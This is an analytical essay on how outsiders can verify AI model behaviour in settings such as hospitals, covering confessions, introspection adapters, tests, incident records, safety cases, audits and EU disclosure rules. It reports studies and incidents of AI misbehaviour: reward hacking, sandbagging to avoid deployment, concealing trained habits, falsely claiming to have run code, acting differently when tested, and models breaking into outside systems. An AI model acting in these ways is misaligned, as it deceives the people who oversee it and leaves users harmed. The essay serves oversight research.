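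Training rewards the answer and the confession separately. The answer is scored on the usual mixture of correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats in its answer and then admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also receives the full reward for the confession. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI trained confessions in a quarter of the training episodes and did not train the answer in those episodes.

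The judge can be fooled, so the model might simply learn to write convincing denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to win. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10% chance of writing code that works and a 50% chance of writing code that only fools the tests, so training on the answer favours cheating. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time. An honest confession can point to the lines that game the test, which are much easier to check than the original problem. If d is the probability that the judge accepts a false denial and h the probability that it accepts an honest admission, honesty earns more on average whenever

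h > d

When d is 50%, the judge has to verify only slightly more than half of the honest admissions, regardless of the original task's difficulty.

OpenAI tested this reasoning with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the reasoning for faults that are easy to confirm once pointed out, but many clinical faults are harder to confirm than a word count.

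### What the model doesn't confess

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. It is easy to misread this as the share of violations that went unconfessed, but it is a share of *all* cases, including those where the model behaved well:

share of violations missed = 4.4% / share of cases with a violation

The model would have failed to confess roughly 9% of its violations if it had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

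Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it had seldom accused itself falsely even before. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, except in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, where confessions seemed to get worse. Most of the misses there were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score above 50%, which would have stopped its deployment. A developer would need to know this motive to work out what to fix, although a doctor could correct the answers without it.

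OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This eases worries about deception much more than worries about medical errors. If the ward assistant overlooked the note of the daughter's phone call, it will list the allergy instruction in its confession and mark it as met. Going through the instructions again may catch some slips, but someone still needs to read the record even when the confession reports no problems.

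A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may not confess in response to "questions we did not know to ask for". They also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer. In many of these tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning.

### Introspection adapters

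In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for habits that last beyond one answer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a network and remove again without changing the original weights. The researchers started by fine-tuning hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to have different habits, so they knew what each copy had been trained to do. One copy brought up tidal pools in any context, another played down fire risks, and a third added errors when asked to fix spelling.

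They then trained a single adapter across many of these copies. Whichever copy they attached it to, the adapter had to make that copy describe its own habit in reply to a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. In symbols, M is the base model, Δᵢ the weights that give copy i its habit, A the adapter, x the question and y a correct description of the habit. Training adjusts A to minimise

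L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A) ]

Here p is the probability that the copy, with the adapter attached, assigns to the correct description, and E is the average over all copies and questions. The loss falls as the correct descriptions become more probable. Because one adapter has to work for hundreds of habits, it can't succeed by memorising a single description. It must use whatever traces each habit has left in the copy's weights.

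This design largely avoids the fixed-point problem, in which training a model to describe itself changes the behaviour it describes. The model runs without the adapter in daily use. Testers attach the adapter only to ask questions, so the answers describe a model that the reporting training did not change.

A further training stage discourages the adapter from reporting habits that the copies don't have. The researchers had the adapter report on held-back copies, and another model scored each report from 1 to 10 against the known habit. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. They then trained the adapter to raise the probability of the better report in each pair relative to the worse one. This made it more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of habit.

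### How much the adapters find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 worrying habits each, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or inventing citations, and then trained them not to admit it. Even before that second step, models trained on examples of a habit admitted it in only about 9% of answers, compared with about 51% for models trained on documents describing it. Training on a description evidently makes a habit much easier for a model to report.

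In the test, an AI investigator questions a model with the help of one tool and then makes ten guesses about the habit. It makes 16 attempts per model, and an attempt succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% with their adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, because the current version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for a tool that doesn't look inside the model. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Even a successful attempt can leave an auditor with nine wrong guesses to rule out, and all ten guesses were wrong in 41% of attempts with the adapter.

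Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model with 52 related habits, all meant to exploit flaws in the automatic scorer used to train it. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the aim behind them. The reported habits are useful leads for a developer, but removing them one at a time would leave their common cause in place.

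In some models with deliberately concealed behaviour, the adapters gave a signal where earlier methods had found nothing reliable. But with the adapter, 15.8% of answers from models that didn't sandbag also contained claims of sandbagging, compared with 33.0% from two models that did. A single claim therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is sandbagging. Many answers together could separate the two groups if all models that don't sandbag had a similar rate of false alarms, but whether they do is unknown. The 15.8% comes from models with other harmful habits, and there was no harmless model of that size as a control.

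The adapter's reports also depend on which models it was trained on. Adding models with harmless roles to the training set cut its average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harmful habits. If so, the people who choose the training examples partly determine what the adapter will find.

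Habits that were already in the base model are harder to detect. The researchers tested this with two habits, using adapters that had not gone through the preference stage. The adapters reported the habits in 22% and 26% of answers when the habits were added after adapter training, but in 8% and 10% when the base model had them from the start. The hospital's problem is more like the second case, since nobody implanted the ward assistant's tendency to overlook old brand names.

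### Invented habits

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), who were not part of the original group, tested introspection adapters in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They used eight fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked each version 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers named the habit.

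The adapter's hit rate ranged from 1.00 to 0.00. It reliably detected a habit of slipping French phrases into English replies but never detected a habit of replying entirely in French. In the two worst cases, at least 99% of answers confidently described a habit that the model did not have, as did 59% of answers across all eight versions. For the French-phrase habit, changing only the fine-tuning settings reduced detection from near-perfect to almost none. An error rate measured on one vendor's model may therefore not apply to another's, even for the same habit.

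Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new adapter for each model, using that model and its fine-tuning data. Their adapter keeps the network's activations close to the pattern that the fine-tuning data produces, while a second part of the training stops the model from merely performing the habit. It averaged a hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, but 29% of its answers were invented, which is still a lot for anyone who has to investigate them. Independent raters also found fewer inventions, but they saw a smaller improvement.

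An adapter exposed to the fine-tuning data might only be summarising it. To check, the researchers built adapters for the French-switching model at several stages of its training. The data was the same throughout, but the hit rate stayed at or below 0.08 while the model had barely learned the habit and rose above 0.50 once it had learned it. In this check, which covered only one habit, the report changed when the behaviour did, as it must to support warranted trust.

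Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found something similar in models trained to explain their answers. Even when the training explanations described a slightly different model, the trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than that of the model described. This is encouraging for products that change often, but it happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour. The method also needs behaviour that varies. Guo and colleagues point out that a model which refuses almost every harmful request learns only to report that nothing would change its refusal. A fault that appears in one draft out of a thousand would presumably give a model just as little to learn from.

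### A separate reviewer inside the model

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could affect those answers. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid this by putting an "honest persona" into an adapter that stays off while the model answers, then comes on to review the answer and pass or fail it. They tested it on the same kind of scorer-exploiting model that Shenoy and colleagues used. With the best of several wordings of the request, the persona correctly classified 96.6% of flawed answers and 95.3% of clean ones. An untrained Llama model given the same answers identified only 46.1% of the flawed ones.

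Some of the persona's reviews even included the motive that the introspection adapter had missed. In one, it wrote, "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". The persona's task was easier in one respect, because it was reviewing a particular answer and had been told what kind of fault to look for.

Half of the answers in this test were flawed. If only 1 draft in 100 were flawed, the same reviewer would flag about 97 of the 100 flawed drafts in a batch of 10,000, along with about 465 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only one flag in six would be correct, and doctors who found that most flags were false might stop reading them.

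*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) extends the idea to questions of any kind. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the *observer*, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. They took the correct answers from samples of the assistant's real behaviour and trained the observer only for accuracy. Then they tested it on five kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to users and lying under pressure. The table gives AUROC scores, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

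| Source of the verdict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| The assistant after training on questions about itself | 0.877 |
| The observer | 0.907 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code it had never run, and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that the claim was false. A reliable observer might have saved the files of the user whose coding agent twice said it had written them to disk.

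The paper attributes part of the observer's success to privileged access, because outside models trained on the same data did much worse. That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. An outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the training seems to have worked poorly for the two outside models that received it. The difference between the observer's 0.907 and 0.828 is a more cautious estimate, and some of that must come from the observer's training rather than its access.

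The top score comes from the probabilities the observer assigned to each possible verdict, not from anything it wrote. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability, its AUROC fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor's 0.822. The study covers only one model and yes-or-no questions, and its test for cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases.

### What a regulator would need

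A doctor about to sign a discharge summary needs a report on that summary, which a confession, an honest persona or an observer could give. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the assistant needs to know its standing tendencies, which are what introspection adapters describe. But an adapter's report that the assistant "sometimes leaves out allergies" doesn't include a rate. Reports on single drafts can supply one, because a regulator can count them and correct for known errors:

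true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer as accurate as Dietz and colleagues' persona flags 10% of a hospital's drafts, about 5.8% of the drafts are really flawed, given a detection rate of 96.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. If the false-alarm rate on that hospital's drafts were actually 8%, about 2.3% would be flawed. A regulator would therefore need both rates, measured on the kind of work the assistant will do. The tests would have to include models with nothing to report, to measure how often the method reports faults that don't exist. None of the studies above used patient records or court filings.

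Access to the weights is the next difficulty. An introspection adapter requires the model's weights and many models fine-tuned from the same base. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter requires the weights and the fine-tuning data. A hospital that uses its assistant through a vendor's interface usually has neither the weights nor the data, so a regulator would have to obtain access or supervise the vendor's tests. If the vendor ran the tests alone, it would also choose the examples that shape what the adapter reports. Anyone could request a confession with a message, but only the developer can train a model to write good ones, and readers can't tell from a confession whether the developer kept the two rewards separate.

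A regulator would also need to know that the developer had not used the reports to train the faults away. *Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The ML Safety Newsletter makes the same point about confessions, because using them in training favours dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. Regulators could themselves create pressure to hide faults if they fined a developer for every fault its model confessed, because the cheapest way to avoid fines would be to make the model confess less. Regulators would need training records to check how the reports had been used, and the error rates would have to be measured again after each update to the model.

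Even with all of this in place, a report of a specific fault would be more useful than a report of none, because a hospital can test for a specific fault directly. If the adapter reports no faults, the assistant may be sound, or it may have a fault that the adapter can't detect, like the switch to French. A regulator could reasonably require developers to investigate every plausible fault reported, and refuse to accept a report of no faults in place of tests.

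## Evidence from outside the model: specifications, tests and audits

A hospital can learn a lot about its ward assistant without relying on what the assistant says about itself. The developer may publish rules for the model, test results and an argument that the model is safe. Outsiders may run their own tests, audit the developer or collect reports of accidents. These kinds of evidence support different claims, and buyers can easily confuse them, for instance by reading a rule as a description of what the model does.

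### What a published rule is worth

A behaviour specification is a developer's public statement of how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so a deployer can overrule a user on many matters, but neither can overrule OpenAI's most basic rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Both companies use these documents in training.

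A specification is good evidence of what the developer intends, which helps an outsider tell a fault from a design choice. If the assistant drops a warning because the hospital told it to be brief, the specification may show whether the developer wanted it to obey. It doesn't show how often the model behaves as intended. It is also much more general than the contract a hospital needs, and doesn't cover details such as old brand names for penicillin.

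*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turns specifications into tests of whether models follow them. The software splits a specification into separate statements, writes prompts meant to test each one, collects the model's answers and has other models judge whether the answers comply. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, the study found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

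The test sets a deliberately low bar: a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification, as judged by the developer's own models. Failing is therefore quite damning, but passing is less reassuring because a judge from the same family may miss the same things as the model it judges.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the specifications. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Suppose a model with that rule plays a neurosurgeon, a patient asks how it acquired its knowledge, and it describes a residency. Whether it broke the rule depends on whether the patient was asking if she was talking to a machine, and two careful judges could disagree about that. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios in which two legitimate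 principles conflict and found over 70,000 where twelve leading models diverged significantly. In many of these, the written principles contradicted each other or allowed several readings, so a compliance rate would partly measure how the judge interprets the specification.

### Three hundred clean trials

Behavioural tests support a claim about frequency. Suppose the hospital gives its assistant 300 records, each with a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy, and the assistant flags every conflict. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault can easily fail to appear in 300 tries. If the assistant misses a share p of such conflicts, the probability of a clean run of n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

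(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, and an assistant with a higher miss rate would have missed at least once in more than 95% of test runs of that length. A hospital that sees 20,000 of these conflicts a year could still have as many as 200 misses.

The hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a miss to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000. A single miss in the original 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

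The trials also have to be independent. Running ten records 30 times each gives 300 results, but if the record determines whether the assistant misses the allergy, the hospital has effectively run ten trials and the bound is 26%. Scoring errors also raise the bound. If an automatic scorer notices only 80% of misses, 300 trials with no recorded misses bound the true rate at 1.25%.

All of this assumes that the ward's cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Suppose 2% of the ward's conflicts involve an allergy that appears only in a note of a phone call, and the test set contained none of these. The assistant could miss every one, so the bound for the whole ward is

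0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

More test cases of the familiar kind cannot bring this below 2%. The only way to do that is to find out that such notes exist and test some of them.

The bound also lapses when the developer updates the model or the standing instruction is rewritten, because the hospital's 300 trials were of a system it no longer uses. The old results are still a reason to expect similar results, and may be a good one if the change is small. But the calculation assumes that every trial tested the same system, so a 95% bound on the new version requires new trials.

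### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes test cases differ from real ones in a way that is hard to see from outside. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, against a human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the task involved using tools.

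That experiment asked the models directly, so it does not show whether they think of it unprompted. The best-known figures on that come from system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model. A system card is good evidence that the developer ran the reported tests and got the reported results, but weaker evidence about the model in general, because the developer chose the tests, the settings and what to leave out. Admissions that hurt the developer therefore deserve more weight than good scores.

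Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against what the developer intended) increased in some of the scenarios. This suggests that the model had been behaving at least a little better in those scenarios because it recognised the test.

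Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it saw so many remarks of this kind in preliminary testing, according to the model's card (February 2026). It did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that this model would sabotage its users or developer. METR's main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

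The 3/n rule shows how much this can cost. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of the trials. Those trials say nothing about its conduct at other times, so only the rest count:

bound on failures when the model doesn't suspect a test ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 13% of the trials as tests, 300 trials without a failure still put an upper bound of about 1.15% on the failure rate. If it recognises 90%, only 30 trials count and the bound is about 10%. Nobody knows the true share. Testers can count how often the model remarks that it is being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count is likely to be too low.

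This worst case matters more for some faults than for others. A model that could take a forbidden shortcut may choose differently if it thinks someone is watching. An assistant that overlooks an allergy hasn't chosen to, and recognising the test might make it read more carefully or might make no difference. A hospital should probably worry about evaluation awareness mainly where the assistant has a choice, such as whether to admit that it couldn't open a file.

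### What incident records can prove

An incident in real use removes the doubt about realism. Like the social media posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, it proves that a failure is possible but rarely shows how often the failure occurs.

Even a developer with complete logs can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during three tests of hacking ability. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three cases through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

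The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign that the model could reach the internet, so 4 divided by 481 million is not the incident rate. It also matters that Claude was the reader. It found all four known incidents, which is a good sign, but a reader that catches only half of all incidents would do the same one time in sixteen. Still, preparing the evidence for outside reviewers exposed a gap in the first search, so outside scrutiny had an effect before the reviewers had read anything.

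The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test. These incidents also raise the opposite worry, that a model that has learned to treat tests as harmless exercises could do damage in a real system it mistakes for a test.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. A safety case for the ward assistant might include the claims that dangerous omissions are rare, that doctors catch most of those that occur, and that the hospital would notice quickly if either stopped being true. Each claim would need its own evidence, and readers could challenge each one separately. This is the format's main attraction, since a long list of good test scores gives readers nothing as definite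 to challenge.

OpenAI adopted the idea in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses rewards. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody foresaw.

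OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a fuller account in November, after the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited internet access. It describes separate protections for models in research, in use by staff and in public use, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

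The 35-second figure is the sort of claim a safety case needs, because an outsider with access could time it. But it covers only the time after someone gives the order. If a model does something harmful and no monitor notices for a day, a fast switch prevents very little of the harm. A complete case would also need a measured detection rate, and the hardest evidence to get would be about misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. So far OpenAI has published its own description of these measures, which supports the claim that it has a system of this design but doesn't show how well the system works.

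### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report resembles a safety case and has had more outside scrutiny than most. In its first part, Anthropic argues that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The rating had been "very low" in February. Anthropic raised it because of the break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

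The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining harm. Anthropic is more cautious about the worst case, calling it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour.

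Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their October 2026 review as relatively lightweight. They had less evidence than METR had on two earlier occasions. In October 2025, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR obtained further non-public evidence from the company, in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw a draft of an internal review, answers to its questions and passages missing from the public report on Opus 4.6.

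They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The difference matters because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things at once:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

With made-up values of 10%, 2% and 20%, the product is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If a reviewer finds the evidence for the first and last figures too weak to use, she has to allow that each might be close to 100%, and the bound rises to 2%, or 1 in 50. The risk may still be low, but the argument now depends on a single factor, which rises with each more capable model.

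The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples omitted from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report would therefore have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true.

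The argument from limited capability also has weak spots. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the risk report, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that these tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's occasional failures to follow subtle instructions and its poor choices on an open-ended task, and partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. That judgement was reasonable, but a test hard enough that the model might have failed all of it would have provided stronger support.

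METR has previously agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. Reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much fuller access, METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said they hadn't, though with less confidence than before.

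METR has repeatedly agreed with the company that gives it access. Given its published criticisms, this is unlikely to be out of politeness, and the simplest explanation is that the risk was in fact low. What the reviews add to the verdicts is mostly detail about how little evidence supports them, which readers will miss if they read only the verdicts.

The risk report covers catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging the company that built it, and not how often a hospital's assistant misses an allergy. Its main ground for reassurance is the model's limited ability, which makes the model less able to cause a catastrophe but more likely to misread a chart. A hospital that quotes the "low" rating in its purchasing documents is therefore not giving evidence that the assistant is safe for patients.

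### Independence and access

An assessor's independence matters because a developer has reasons to prefer favourable findings. The assessor also needs access to more than public material to find what the developer left out of it. In practice, outsiders get this access by agreement with the developer, and the agreement usually gives the developer some say over what they publish.

The October review shows the mild form. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The stronger form appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to keep out information that could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were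 redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know that something important is missing. But METR also says that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust its choice between them.

Access can go further without this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Nothing important to the report's conclusions was redacted, except where the report notes otherwise.

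| Assessment | What the assessor saw | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own risk report | Its own models, logs and staff | Judges itself; the public version omits some evidence |
| METR's test of Mythos 5 | The model through its interface, and a little background | Could not put an upper limit on its abilities |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | The internal risk report only | Lightweight; no evidence beyond Anthropic's own account |
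| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Readers can't see most of the key evidence |
| METR's four-company report | Internal models and their raw reasoning | A pilot covering one month |

No row in the table combines full access with full publication. The second column matters less than it might seem for a hospital, which can count the allergies the system misses through the ordinary interface. Deep access matters most for faults that the interface would not show, such as weak monitoring inside the company.

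#### Scoring companies on openness

Outsiders without access can still measure how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

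The fall exaggerates the decline in openness because the researchers had replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI and Midjourney, which ranked at the bottom. The low marks on use and effects are the most relevant to critical domains, since a hospital would want to know what happened when other hospitals used the same model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which also covers 13 organisations, describes progress on reporting use and effects as uneven and warns that developers increasingly share this information privately.

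A company can score highly by publishing a lot, even if its models behave badly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is intended to grade safety practices instead. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades reflect reviewers' judgement of what companies do, and a careful company can still sell a model that misreads drug charts.

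### Proposals for independent audits

In finance, outside auditors check a company's accounts against shared standards, and several proposals would introduce similar audits for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) suggests four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's outside testing with limited access, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Labelling each audit with its level would at least prevent people from mistaking a light review for a thorough one.

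OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes voluntary assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four groups examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

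In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) doubts that auditing is the right model yet. An accountant can check a balance sheet because everyone agrees what it should contain, but Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore argues that outside groups should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that others can check their judgement as well as the company's. This argument is persuasive about loss of control, but it applies much less to an AI assistant on a hospital ward, because a claim such as "flags every allergy conflict on the hospital's list" is already precise enough to audit.

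The most obvious objection is the time required. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check a draft, 30,000 drafts take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and the checking has to start again after the next update. Automatic scoring takes much less staff time, but someone has to measure the scorer's errors. The sensible response is to reserve the smallest bounds for the worst failures and to share results between hospitals that use the same version under similar instructions.

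Developers also object that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets. This risk grows with the number of people who have access. Working on-site reduces it but makes auditors more dependent on the company. Outside testing can also cause accidents. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so an audit regime would need security standards for the auditors' own tests.

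Benchmark gaming is harder to deal with. Cotra notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has simply learned in training to do well on them. Keeping test cases secret helps until they have been used too often. AuditBench plants known faults in copies of a model, so outsiders can measure how many of them an auditor finds.

A company can also hire a friendly auditor. Cotra proposes that auditors publish their evidence and methods, which makes a lenient audit easier to recognise. That works only if the company lets them publish, so the terms on redaction need as much attention as the choice of auditor. The auditor should state on the first page which version it tested, what the developer refused to show it, and what the developer made it remove. A hospital reading the audit could start there.

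## What the law makes developers and deployers disclose

Most of the evidence outsiders have about AI models comes from what developers choose to publish or from access they choose to grant, and developers can stop providing either unless a law requires it. A disclosure law is useful to a hospital or bank if it makes someone measure what a system does and gets the results to people who can act on them. Developers can comply with a duty to publish a risk policy without measuring anything. Mandatory reporting of deaths does produce evidence about how a system behaves, but only after the harm has happened.

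### Developers of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the ward assistant runs on, to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, to give regulators on request. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

They must also inform the companies that build products on their models. The Act's list of required information includes the model's intended tasks, the longest input it accepts and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. The vendor of a ward assistant would have to ask for those, and could argue that it needs them because the Act also entitles it to a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

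The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must run adversarial tests, which try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta declined and has to show compliance some other way.

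Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It must also give evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let a reader check the scoring. If an automatic scorer gets one answer in ten wrong, five samples will include at least one of its mistakes about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

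This comes closer to behavioural transparency than anything else in the law on general-purpose models, because a regulator can compare what the developer intended with what the tests found. The public gets at most a summary. The Code also concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It treats a tendency to invent facts only as a possible contributor to those dangers, so the report need not include how often the model invents a dose.

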